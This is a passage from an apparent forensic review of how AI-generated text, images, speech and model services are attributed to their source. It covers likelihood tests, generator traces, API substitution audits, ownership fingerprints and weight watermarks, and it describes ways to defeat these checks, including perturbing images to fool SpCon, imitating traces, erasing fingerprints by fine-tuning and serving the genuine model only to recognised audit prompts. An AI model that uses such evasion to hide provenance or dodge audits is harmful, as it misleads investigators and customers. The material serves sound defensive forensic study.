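Leaving the true source off the candidate list is most dangerous when it resembles a listed model. Developers sometimes train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a practice called distillation, and the student can pick up the teacher's writing patterns. Ko and colleagues tested this with ATLAS, using only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates. For each of six models with a known teacher, between 63.3% and 93.6% of texts were attributed to that teacher.

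They then tested ATLAS on texts from seven recent models by the Chinese developers of DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi. None of the seven models was on the list. ATLAS attributed 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts, 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. Ko and colleagues describe this as a resemblance and do not claim that any of these models learned from Claude or GPT.

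The resemblance weakens the test as evidence, whatever its cause. If Kimi's texts come out as "Claude" 85.2% of the time, a "Claude" result can favour Claude over Kimi by a factor of at most 1/0.852, or about 1.2. The test could reject all three candidates when none of the add-ons explained a text better than the unadjusted base model, but it did so for at most 0.4% of the texts from any of the seven models. It rejected 68.2% of texts from Falcon3 and 74.6% from Granite 3.0, two other models with no reported distillation from the three families, so this safeguard worked best on the models least likely to cause a false accusation.

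### Texts in another language

*MULTIGHOSTBENCH* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the book benchmark to English, German, Italian, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Five models wrote 928 books, averaging about 59,000 words each. When the training and test books were in the same language and there was enough training data, the best method usually scored close to perfect, but which method was best varied by language.

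Most methods failed when trained in one language and tested in another. Scores for sequence counts and TRACE fell to nearly zero in most language pairs. TRACE failed because its maps change with the language of the text, even between Italian and Spanish. A neural classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a network pre-trained on many languages, did much better. With plenty of training books, it scored 0.981 when trained on Italian and tested on Spanish, but averaged only 0.582 when tested on Chinese. Script alone doesn't explain the drop, since the classifier averaged 0.841 on Russian, which also uses a non-Latin script.

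More training data did not always help. Classifiers trained on at most five Chinese books per model averaged 0.823 on the other languages, while those trained on ten or more averaged 0.629. Greco and colleagues suspect that the larger collection led the network to rely on features peculiar to Chinese. A change of genre could also lower scores more than a change of language. The Italian classifier's score fell from 0.956 to 0.676 on Italian books of unfamiliar genres, well below its score on Spanish books.

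An examiner can avoid part of this problem by asking each candidate model for reference texts similar to the suspect text, such as Spanish product reviews of about the same length. With 1,000 texts per family, ATLAS identified the right family for 80.1% of texts from new versions, more than a leading classifier achieved with 30,000. The approach fails if the provider has retired the version in question or if the true source isn't among the candidates.

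### Rewritten text

MAABench's four settings and the two book benchmarks do not cover text that someone has deliberately reworded. Shetty and colleagues expect TRACE to withstand rewording better than classifiers, but they have not tested this. If one model rewrites another's text, most of the words come from the rewriting model, and the trace will probably point to it. The examiner would then have correctly identified the source of the wording, but would not know which model supplied the content.

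Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, worked out how much editing it takes to make detection impossible. In their model, an editor replaces each token with probability ε and can choose the replacement freely. Let R be the largest factor by which the machine favours any word over the human writer it most resembles, across all contexts. No test can then work if

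ε ≥ 1 − 1/R

If a machine is never more than 1.25 times as likely as a particular person to choose a word, replacing 20% of the tokens can be enough to make its text statistically identical to that person's. If it is 10 times as likely to choose even one word in some context, an editor needs to replace 90%. When the editor replaces less than the required share, the error rates of the best test shrink towards zero as the text gets longer.

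The result concerns telling a machine from a human, but the mathematics does not require the other writers to be human, so under the same assumptions the boundary also applies to telling one model from another. Two models that share training data probably have a smaller R than a model and a person, so they would need less editing to become indistinguishable. The boundary assumes that the editor knows both sources exactly, which real editors do not.

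Li and colleagues also found that limiting the influence of single tokens, as ATLAS does, is a partial remedy. When they replaced 20% of machine-written text with human passages at random positions, the limit raised the detection rate of Binoculars, a widely used detector, by 27 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate. On a separate benchmark with a wider range of alterations, the gains were smaller and varied between detectors.

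### The claim that attribution is impossible

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) argues that attribution is fundamentally difficult. It uses a framework that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study how a language can be learned from examples. An observer sees an endless stream of outputs from one unknown model, in which every text the model can produce eventually appears. After each output, the observer names a model. Identification succeeds if the observer eventually settles on the right model and never changes the answer again.

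The result depends on whether the list of candidates is finite and on whether a model counts as just a set of possible texts or as a set of texts with probabilities:

| | Set of possible texts | Texts with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite list | Not identifiable in general | Not identifiable in general |
| Finite list | Identifiable | Not always identifiable |

The top row follows from Gold's work. If one model can write any number of x's in a row, and infinitely many others each stop at some maximum length, no finite amount of evidence can confirm the unlimited model. For example, if the longest string so far has 50 x's, the model that stops at 50 fits as well as the unlimited one. Cebrian and colleagues compare this with fine-tuning, further training that could in principle restrict a model to any chosen collection of texts.

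On a finite list of sets, each model has a "tell-tale" collection of texts that eventually rules out every smaller rival. The remaining case, a finite list with probabilities, is the paper's new result, and two models are enough to prove it. Both write strings of x's of any length n, with these probabilities:

| Length n | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1/2ⁿ − 1/2ⁿ⁺² | 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺² |
| Even | 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 1/2ⁿ − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ |

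Both models can produce every string, so no string rules either out. The framework also lets an adversary choose the order in which the strings appear. If the adversary presents x, xx, xxx and so on, the stream looks the same whichever model is the source, so the observer can never tell which one it is.

The proof is correct, but it depends on the adversary. Summing the probabilities shows that Model 1 writes strings of odd length half the time and Model 2 does so five times in six. Anyone who sees 100 randomly sampled outputs can count those of odd length and attribute the outputs to Model 2 if there are at least 67. The chance of error is below 1 in 1,000 whichever model is the source. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling could reveal the difference in frequencies, yet in summarising their result they call attribution in realistic settings "provably impossible, even with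 unlimited data".

The framework's unlimited stream contains every text but omits how often the model writes each one, and the methods in this section rely on those frequencies. This refutes their argument that the framework is the most favourable case for an investigator because whatever fails with unlimited data must also fail with little. With random samples and a finite list of models that have different probabilities, comparing likelihoods eventually identifies the right model.

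The argument is stronger when someone selects which texts to release. A propagandist who generates a thousand posts and publishes the fifty that sound least like the model distorts the frequencies, as the adversary in the proof does. An examiner should therefore treat a curated set of posts as weaker evidence than an unfiltered folder of outputs from a suspect's computer.

### Candidates that double every six months

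Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how fast the list of candidates grows. They used a Stanford catalogue that recorded 359 language models and 112 datasets by January 2025. If C is the number of closed models, O the number of open ones and D the number of datasets, and each fine-tuned model uses only one dataset, the number of possible candidates is

N = C + O · (1 + D)

N grew from around ten in 2019 to above 30,000 by the start of 2025, doubling every 0.50 years. If a fine-tuned model can combine up to three datasets, the doubling time falls to 0.28 years.

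The 30,000 are possible models, and only about 1% of them appear in the catalogue as releases. But the formula leaves out models that people fine-tune on private data, so the true number could be higher or lower.

A longer list of candidates also requires only a little more text. Doubling the list halves each candidate's starting probability, so the examiner needs a likelihood ratio twice as large. If the true model's log-likelihood exceeds its rivals' by 0.05 per token, as in the earlier example, this takes about 14 more tokens. Raising a candidate's probability from 1 in 30,000 to 95% would take roughly 265 tokens on average.

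The growth is a problem because the new candidates are so similar to the old ones. If a lightly fine-tuned model differs from its parent by only 0.001 per token, moving from even odds to 95% confidence takes around 2,900 tokens, and the examiner needs a copy of each model or a good stand-in for it. Many reports will be able to identify only the model family, which can still point to a provider if the family is closed.

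Enough computing power exists to investigate a single case. Cebrian and colleagues optimistically estimate that the Frontier supercomputer could score a 100,000-token document against all known models in about 1.3 seconds, but would need around 200 years to score a year of American AI-generated text. An investigator who uses invoices, browser histories or account records to draw up a short list of suspect models avoids the long search and most of its false matches.

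### How much one short text can reveal

Random sampling defeats the adversary in the proof, but a single short text remains hard to attribute. In 2023 Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any test, however clever. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. They showed that

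AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. If a test flags a share x of the texts from one source, it can flag at most x + TV of those from the other, because the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in any given set differ by at most TV. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the second share against the first, so it can be at most the area under the highest possible curve, which is the expression on the right.

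With TV = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible test would catch at most 11% of the texts, so a match would have a likelihood ratio of at most 11. Sadasivan and colleagues applied the formula to human and machine text, but it holds for any two sources, including two models.

The formula gives an upper bound on AUROC, which the best test may not reach. For the two models that write x's, TV is 1/3, so the bound is 0.78. The best test on a single string checks whether its length is even, and its AUROC is 0.67.

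The ceiling rises with more text because TV is a property of the whole sample. Suppose a certain turn of phrase appears in 55% of the passages from one model and 45% of those from another, and that this is the only difference between them. For one passage, TV is 0.1. For several independent passages from the same source, the examiner can count how many contain the phrase:

| Passages | TV | Ceiling on AUROC | AUROC of the best test |
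|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The gain requires that the passages come from one source. Four hundred posts from one account may meet this requirement, but posts on the same theme from different accounts do not unless other evidence connects them.

The table also assumes that the examiner knows the 55% and the 45%. In practice, examiners have to estimate such rates from reference texts, and more text from the suspect does not correct a poor estimate. That is why whole books did not solve the problem for Shetty and colleagues. Longer texts reduce errors that come from chance, but not errors that come from using the wrong genre or an incomplete list of models. Shetty and colleagues also describe adapting TRACE to texts under 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) as an open problem, and most disputed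 posts, emails and essays are far shorter than that.

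## Attributing unmarked images, audio and video from generator traces

An examiner can measure far more in an image than in a short text, so there are many more places to find traces of the generator. But these traces are mostly in detail too fine for a viewer to notice, and compression and resizing damage that detail first.

### Where the traces come from

Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture and use a decoder to turn it into pixels at the end. Developers train the decoder together with an encoder, which compresses pictures, so that a picture loses little when it is compressed and restored. The two form a network called an autoencoder. In SDXL, an open-weight image model, the compressed version of a 1,024-pixel square has 65,536 numbers, or one for every 48 colour values. The decoder supplies the missing detail using rules it learned in training, and it applies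 the same rules across the whole picture. When it enlarges the compressed grid, a step called upsampling, it computes several neighbouring pixels from the same stored numbers. Those pixels therefore depend on each other in a pattern that repeats across the picture.

The Fourier transform makes such patterns measurable. It rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for fine texture, and a repeating pattern adds strength at particular frequencies. *PRISM* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2025) divides the spectrum of each colour channel into 64 rings and records the average strength and phase (the alignment of the waves) in each. Trained on these 384 numbers from labelled pictures, its software correctly identified which of six generators was used for 92.0% of pictures. Its accuracy averaged 81.6% on four other image collections. Some of the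 six generators are old, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Researchers first found these traces in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the 2010s. In 2019 Francesco Marra and colleagues showed that each GAN leaves its own pattern in its pictures, and Ning Yu and colleagues trained a network to recognise the patterns (recounted in Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics*). Diffusion models, which have since replaced GANs for most purposes, also leave traces. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, filtered pictures from 25 recent generators before giving them to a classifier. The classifier still worked without the low frequencies, which carry most of the visible content, but its accuracy collapsed without the high ones.

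### The reconstruction test

An examiner who can download a suspect model's autoencoder can test a picture by encoding and decoding it twice, without running the rest of the model. If the picture came from that autoencoder's decoder, the first pass should change it little, because the decoder can already produce it. A picture from elsewhere should change more on the first pass, which forces it into a form the decoder can produce, and much less on the second.

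The simplest version of the test measures how much an image changes after one pass through an autoencoder, but that change also depends on the picture's content. A photograph of a clear sky reconstructs well in almost any autoencoder, while a crowd scene reconstructs badly even in the one that produced it. AEDR, an earlier method, therefore runs a second pass, divides the second change by the first, and adjusts the result for how uniform the picture is. This works very well on untouched files, but compression and other edits shift the ratio.

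Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, present a test called SpCon that compares the two changes separately at each frequency:

1. Resize the picture to the autoencoder's native resolution.
2. Pass it through the encoder and decoder, and subtract the original from the result.
3. Pass the result through again, and subtract the first result from the second.
4. Split both differences by colour channel (red, green and blue) and into 16 frequency bands, and measure the energy in each of the 48 parts.
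5. For each part, compute how much the energy fell between the first difference and the second.
6. Compare these 48 values with those of reference pictures from known sources.

With x₀ for the resized picture and P for one round trip,

x₁ = P(x₀), r₁ = x₁ − x₀
x₂ = P(x₁), r₂ = x₂ − x₁
z = log(energy of r₁ in the part) − log(energy of r₂ in the part)

An invented example with two frequency bands shows why the split helps. Suppose the energy falls from 8 to 2 in the first band and stays at 2 in the second. The band ratios are 4 and 1, and the overall ratio is 10/4 = 2.5. If an edit cuts both energies in the first band to a quarter, they become 2 and 0.5. The band ratios are still 4 and 1, but the overall ratio drops to 4/2.5 = 1.6. A test based on the overall ratio would therefore register the edit as a change of source. Real edits rarely scale both energies in a band equally, so their effect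 only partly cancels out of the band's ratio.

In step 6, the software fits a probability distribution to 100 reference pictures per source, once unedited and once after each of six common edits. It computes how probable the 48 values are if the suspect model made the picture. If it also has references from other sources, it subtracts the log probability of the values under those sources from the log probability under the suspect model. The result has the form of a log-likelihood ratio, but its scale depends on the fitted distributions, so the examiner still needs a threshold tested on separate pictures.

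Wang and colleagues tested SpCon on seven open-weight generators, including SDXL and FLUX.2, with ordinary photographs as an eighth source. They used unedited images and 34 edited versions, 16 of which involved kinds of edit absent from the fitting data. The table gives averages over all 35 conditions.

| Test | References available to the examiner | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEDR, the best earlier method | None | 0.82 | 0.53 |
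| SpCon, suspect only | Pictures from the suspect model | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| SpCon, outside references | Also photographs and one generator not in the test | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| SpCon, known rivals | Also pictures from every rival source in the test | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The bottom row assumes a closed candidate set, meaning the examiner has samples from every possible source. The row above it is a better guide when the true source may be missing from the list. On unaltered images the differences are small, and AEDR even beats the suspect-only version.

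### Why average precision matters

AUROC is the probability that a random picture from the source scores higher than a random one from elsewhere. Average precision measures how concentrated the source's pictures are near the top of a ranked list, which is closer to an investigator's problem. It is computed by ranking all the pictures by score, finding the share that came from the source from the top of the list down to each of the source's pictures, and averaging those shares.

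Suppose 3 of 24 pictures came from the suspect model, and they rank first, second and sixth. The shares of correct pictures down to those ranks are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the average precision is 0.83. The AUROC is 0.95, because only 3 of the 63 pairs of one picture from the model and one from elsewhere are in the wrong order. Now suppose there are ten times as many pictures from elsewhere, and 30 of them rank above the third picture from the model. The AUROC is unchanged, but the average precision falls to 0.70, because only 3 of the top 33 pictures are now correct.

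In the SpCon tests, one picture in eight came from the suspect model. Wang and colleagues recalculated average precision for a search in which only one in 128 does. On the edited pictures, average precision fell to 0.64 with known rivals, 0.52 with outside references and 0.31 with the suspect model alone, while AEDR scored 0.19. An examiner searching a large folder can use the scores to decide what to look at first, but many of the highest-ranked pictures will not have come from the suspect model.

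They also set one threshold per suspect model, aiming for 1% false positives, and applied it to pictures that had gone through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from their rates.

| Test | Source's pictures flagged | Other pictures flagged | Likelihood ratio if flagged | Likelihood ratio if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEDR | 16.0% | 0.46% | about 35 | 0.84 |
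| SpCon, suspect only | 9.1% | 0.21% | about 43 | 0.91 |
| SpCon, outside references | 39.5% | 0.33% | about 120 | 0.61 |
| SpCon, known rivals | 66.1% | 0.69% | about 96 | 0.34 |

If the odds start even, a flag in the bottom row raises the probability to about 99%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 25%. In the suspect-only row, the absence of a flag barely changes the probability. The false positive rates are so low that a handful of pictures could change the ratios considerably, and the rates apply only to the sources in the test.

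Each picture went through a platform once, and repeated handling does more damage. SpCon with known rivals had an AUROC above 0.99 after a moderate resize and 0.98 after moderate JPEG compression, but 0.77 after both in succession. Across three sequences of three edits, it averaged 0.64. Cropping was the worst single edit, with an AUROC of 0.75 when only the middle five-eighths of each side remained.

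### Classifiers and matching from a few examples

The reconstruction test needs the model's autoencoder, so nobody outside the company can run it on a closed model, but they can train a classifier using only sample pictures. Livne and colleagues' classifier, RPA, cuts a picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, scores every candidate generator on each square and averages the scores. In an experiment with 20 generators, it identified the right one 86.9% of the time from a single square and 98.6% of the time from the whole picture. If errors on the 256 squares in a picture were independent, the combined answer would almost never be wrong, so some errors must affect many squares at once.

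With 750 training pictures per generator, RPA identified the correct generator out of 25 for 98.9% of pictures in DRAGON, a collection made under controlled conditions. Its accuracy was 95.0% on the 27 generators in OpenFake, which was gathered in the wild and includes closed models. The best of four earlier classifiers scored 62.0% on DRAGON and 57.3% on OpenFake. RPA takes about 3 milliseconds per picture regardless of the number of candidate generators, while SpCon takes about 0.4 seconds per candidate.

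These figures may partly reflect generation settings. DRAGON contains one configuration per generator, so a classifier could learn the effects of a particular number of diffusion steps instead of traces of the model itself. A network trained on OpenFake and given a new final layer for DRAGON's generators still reached 96.6%, which suggests some tolerance to different settings, but Livne and colleagues have not tested the effect of changing them.

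New generators appear too often for anyone to collect hundreds of pictures from each before it first turns up in a case. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a search. Its system, LIDA, keeps a database of one to ten pictures from each generator and attributes a new picture to the generator of the closest match.

LIDA suppresses the visible content by using only the last three binary digits of each colour value. A value of 200 ends in 000 and becomes black, while 201 ends in 001 and becomes white. A network pre-trained on real photographs then compares the resulting noise patterns. An examiner can show the matching pictures to others, as with TRACE's maps of books.

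Accuracy is much lower with so few examples. On nine generators, where guessing would be right 11% of the time, LIDA identified the correct one 40.4% of the time with one example per generator and 54.0% with ten. RPA, with a new final layer fitted to the same number of examples, reached 47.7% to 52.0% with one and about 72% with ten. At these rates, a match is useful only as a lead. Accuracy also depends on whether the examples resemble the disputed image in size and compression.

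### When the true source is missing

Generators are easy to add to a retrieval system, but if the true source may not be among them, the system still needs a rule for rejecting every candidate.

Livne and colleagues tested such a rule by training RPA on 17 of the OpenFake generators, then showing it pictures from those 17 and the other ten. The software rejected a picture if its highest score did not exceed the second-highest by enough. They report an open-set classification rate of 0.875, averaged over five random choices of the 17. This rate is the share of known pictures that the software accepts and attributes correctly, averaged over every possible rate of wrongly accepting unknown pictures. A perfect system would score 1, but this one could not exceed about 0.96, the classifier's accuracy on known sources.

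The average doesn't show how well the software performs in the part of the range that matters most in an accusation, where it is allowed to wrongly accept only 1% of unknown pictures. It also combines easy and hard unknowns. The classifier was worst at rejecting pictures from fine-tuned versions of known models, which it confidently assigned to a close relative. An unknown generator unrelated to the listed ones is much less likely to cause a false accusation.

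Adding new generators is quick once someone has collected images from them. Refitting only the final layer for all 27 generators took about two minutes and gave 85.1% accuracy on the ten new ones, but accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. An examiner should therefore recheck the error rates for the old candidates whenever new ones are added.

### Shared autoencoders and base models

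Developers often reuse an existing autoencoder that works well because training a good one is expensive. The reconstruction test then has little basis for telling apart the generators that share it. Wang and colleagues applied SpCon to three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Medium, Large and Large Turbo) that have byte-identical autoencoders. With known rivals, it distinguished Medium from Large with an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Comparisons with Large Turbo did somewhat better, at 0.68 and 0.73. A flag may therefore be strong evidence that an image did not come from an unrelated generator, but do little to rule out a product that uses the same autoencoder.

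Classifiers can sometimes separate such products because they can also use traces from outside the decoder. About ten of the 25 generators in DRAGON share SDXL's autoencoder, yet RPA attributed 98.9% of all the images correctly. The other traces presumably come from earlier stages of generation or from the fixed settings. This method needs labelled images from every related model, which an investigator will rarely have for privately modified models.

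Even distinct autoencoders from one family can be hard to tell apart after images are shared on social platforms. In a test with all seven generators, SpCon correctly attributed 99.8% of untouched images and 87.2% of shared ones. It attributed 17.7% of the shared images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to version 1.5.

The family may also include models from more than one company. Livne and colleagues grouped the OpenFake generators by the similarity of their traces, without specifying in advance which were related. HiDream, a model from another developer that reuses the Flux autoencoder, fell into the same group as most of the Flux models. An examiner who reports "Flux" when the evidence supports only "a model with Flux's autoencoder" could accuse the wrong company. The examiner should check which other products use the autoencoder before naming a provider.

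### The Biden robocall and other synthetic speech

Pindrop's attribution of the New Hampshire robocall to ElevenLabs' technology is still a useful case because the FCC's inquiry later supported it. The inquiry used evidence from phone companies, emails and payments, so it avoided the errors a trace analysis might make, although Pindrop's result was already public. The reported suspension of the user's account also supports the attribution.

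But one confirmed case cannot establish an error rate, because a tool that names the right engine only 60% of the time would probably have succeeded here too.

Many speech generators use a vocoder, the counterpart to the image decoder, to turn a compact description of the sound into a waveform. Two voice products with the same vocoder could leave similar traces. Since ElevenLabs does not publish its models, outsiders could compare the robocall with samples of the company's output but could not run a reconstruction test.

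A traditional phone line also carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, while a generated file may extend well above 10,000. If speech traces lie mostly in the higher frequencies, as image traces lie in fine texture, a phone call removes most of them. Pindrop's match suggests that some useful traces survived. The accuracy figures for images don't show how often they would survive in other calls, so an examiner would need error rates measured on phone recordings from current speech engines.

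Video gives an examiner more material, but neighbouring frames are so alike that 300 frames provide far fewer than 300 independent tests. Many video generators also compress several frames together, so a reconstruction test has to use the video autoencoder and enough consecutive frames. Relations between frames might also carry traces of the generator. In *Who Generated This 3D Asset?*, Ma, Liang and Tao (2026) similarly found that generators of three-dimensional objects differ in how consistent an object looks from different sides. Their software combined views from four directions with measurements of shape and texture, and identified which of 22 generators had made an object with 97.2% accuracy. With fewer than five training examples per generator, accuracy was 77.2%. They did not test video.

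### Erased and imitated traces

How easily someone can erase a trace depends on what they know about the test. Wang and colleagues altered pictures to make SpCon miss them, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Their two attacks that used only public information reduced the AUROC of SpCon with known rivals from almost 1 to about 0.95. When the attacker also had the examiner's fitted reference distributions, a change of a single step cut it to 0.31. The altered pictures then usually scored as less like the suspect model's work than pictures from other sources did.

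SpCon therefore works best against attackers if the examiner keeps the reference distributions secret. In court, however, the other side may reasonably demand them to check the result. An examiner could disclose them to an opposing expert under a confidentiality order, or refit the test with new reference pictures after each disclosure, though nobody has measured how much refitting would help.

The attacks that used only public information did less damage than ordinary resizing followed by JPEG compression, which left an AUROC of 0.77. A faint or missing trace is therefore poor evidence that anyone tried to hide the source.

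Someone could also imitate a trace. To find out what RPA responds to, Livne and colleagues put the fine texture of one generator's picture into real photographs, plain grey fields and pictures from other generators. As they strengthened the texture, RPA increasingly attributed the result to the texture's source generator. The effect persisted, though more weakly, when they shuffled the texture in small blocks, so the classifier does not need the pattern to fit the picture. They were studying how the trace works and did not test RPA against a determined forger. The SpCon team did not test attempts to make outside pictures pass as the suspect model's work either.

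Genuine content can also pick up a generator's trace by accident. If someone retouches a real photograph with an AI tool that passes the whole picture through its autoencoder, the saved copy probably carries that decoder's trace even in the parts that look untouched. A reconstruction test might then correctly identify the last decoder to process the picture, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the scene never happened. Studying the trace more closely cannot settle whether the scene is real, but comparing the file with an earlier copy or with other photographs of the same event can.

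## Identifying the model itself from its weights or its answers

An investigator sometimes has access to the suspected source as well as the disputed item. The source may be an online service that answers queries or a file of weights (a model's parameters) on a suspect's computer. A disputed email has a fixed length and an unknown prompt, but the investigator can send a service any prompt and collect as many answers as the budget allows. This removes most of the difficulty with short texts, because small differences between models that are undetectable in one passage become clear over several hundred answers.

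The result applies to the service at the time of the test. Providers change models, so the examiner still has to show that the service ran the same model when the disputed text appeared.

### Does the service run the model it claims?

Customers who use a model through a programming interface usually see only the model's name and the returned text. A provider can save money by running a compressed version, or a cheaper model, under the same name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the service with a trusted copy, such as the weights that the developer published:

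1. Send the same prompts to both, several times each.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which the tokens agree.
3. Average this count for pairs from the trusted copy (a), pairs from the service (b) and mixed pairs (c).
4. Compute a + b − 2c.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, recompute the value each time, and see how often chance gives one as large.

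If both groups come from the same model, the value should be near zero. If answers agree at 20 positions within the first group, 22 within the second and 15 across the groups, the value is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each. A flag shows that a service's answers differ from the trusted copy's, but not why.

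LLMmap tries to identify a model by sending it a few carefully chosen queries and finding the closest match in a database of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 model offerings, 11 matched a model other than the one on sale. When the researchers tested LLMmap on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. These rates give a mismatch a likelihood ratio of about 32 in favor of substitution. If all 24 offerings were honest, one would expect fewer than one false mismatch, so chance is a poor explanation for 11.

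The names it returns are less certain. Two resellers' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues point out that a substitute can resemble the claimed model on standard tasks, but a stronger model missing from the database would explain the result at least as well. Conversely, "Gemini-2.5-flash" matched its name at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, against 84% through Google. The resellers may have run the right model with its reasoning switched off.

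### Honest settings and partial substitution

Honest providers also alter a model's answers, by changing the temperature, penalising repetition or adding their own instructions. A dishonest provider may replace only one answer in ten. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, separate the two cases by assuming that settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. Their test needs the claimed model's weights:

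1. Compute how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, relative to what the model's own answers would score, in standard deviations.
2. Choose the one temperature at which these scores balance out across the whole batch.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with a threshold from the genuine model, run under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

The researchers tested 26 honest services with batches of 200 requests, and no service had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model. In one of those, the test almost never caught it, even when the old release wrote a quarter of the answers.

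The test's results depend heavily on which configurations are listed as ordinary. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off the list, the test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits and a service that openly adds its own instructions in 79% to 99%. An examiner should ask the provider about its settings before treating a flag as evidence of substitution.

A provider could also recognise test prompts and use the genuine model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

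### Planted ownership marks

*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes the usual design of an ownership mark, in which the developer trains or edits the model to give one particular answer to a secret prompt. To test a suspect service, the developer sends the prompt and checks whether the reply begins with that answer.

One such method, Chain & Hash, uses ten secret questions. As *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) explains, a cryptographic hash assigns each question an answer from a list of 256, and two correct answers count as a match. Suppose an unrelated model picked its answers from the same list at random. The probability of at least two matches would be

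1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 · (1/256) · (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,500. For three matches it would be about 1 in 140,000. A real unrelated model would rarely give any answer on the list, so the true figures should be much lower.

The calculation assumes that the owner chose the questions before seeing the suspect model. Under the same random-answer assumption, an owner who tried 2,560 questions on a rival's model would find about ten that matched. An examiner should therefore ask for proof that the list of questions predates the dispute, such as a trusted timestamp on its hash.

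Published results conflict on how well these marks last. In *The Shape of Ownership*, models still gave 60% to 90% of the secret answers after quantization, well over the two answers that the rule requires. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning erased Chain & Hash completely, and that merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, quickly erased it too. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its own marks survived fine-tuning almost perfectly. The last two papers each propose a new mark, so their tests may have been chosen to favor it. A missing ownership mark is weak evidence that a model is unrelated to the marked one, since whoever took the model may have erased the mark by fine-tuning.

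### Descent from a base model

*modelDNA* (2026) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a large public library of models, have no parent model listed. A cryptographic hash can identify only an exact copy of a published model, so the examiner has to compare any other model with known models for similarity.

Training gives many unrelated networks a common structure, which makes them look alike in a direct comparison. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, remove this shared part and score how similar the remainders are. On small test models, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from unrelated models. It also separated them from distilled models, which do not inherit their teacher's weights. Among public LLaMA-2 models, it correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. The score is symmetric, so the examiner needs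 release dates or other records to decide which model came first.

Merging models leaves a simple arithmetic relation between their weights. If a weight is 0.20 in model A, 0.60 in model B and 0.32 in the suspect model, a mixture of 70% A and 30% B would explain it. The same proportions should fit the other weights, and *modelDNA* estimates these proportions by least squares. For one published merge, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

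Without the weights, an examiner can test whether the suspect model's answers match its supposed parent's more often than unrelated models' do, as *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes. Another query-based test, in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), recognised 64 of 70 merged variants of Llama-3-8B. Such tests may have trouble distinguishing between a model derived from the parent's weights and one distilled from its outputs, because both answer like the parent.

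Tracing a model's descent identifies the developer of its base model, who probably had nothing to do with the disputed content. Investigators who have the weights can also test the model directly against the text. If a disputed post is much more probable under a suspect's private fine-tuned model than under the public model it was built from, that is evidence that the post came from the private model rather than from an ordinary user of the public one.

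### Watermarks in open weights

Users of an open-weight model can skip the step that watermarks its output, so researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights instead. One way is to train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the last layer. This layer multiplies the model's internal state h by a matrix U to get the score of every token. They replace U with U + ΔW, so the scores become

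Uh + ΔWh

The second term raises the scores of tokens on a secret green list, which depends on the meaning of the preceding text. For each token, the detector takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the marked model to its probability under the original, then averages these values over all tokens.
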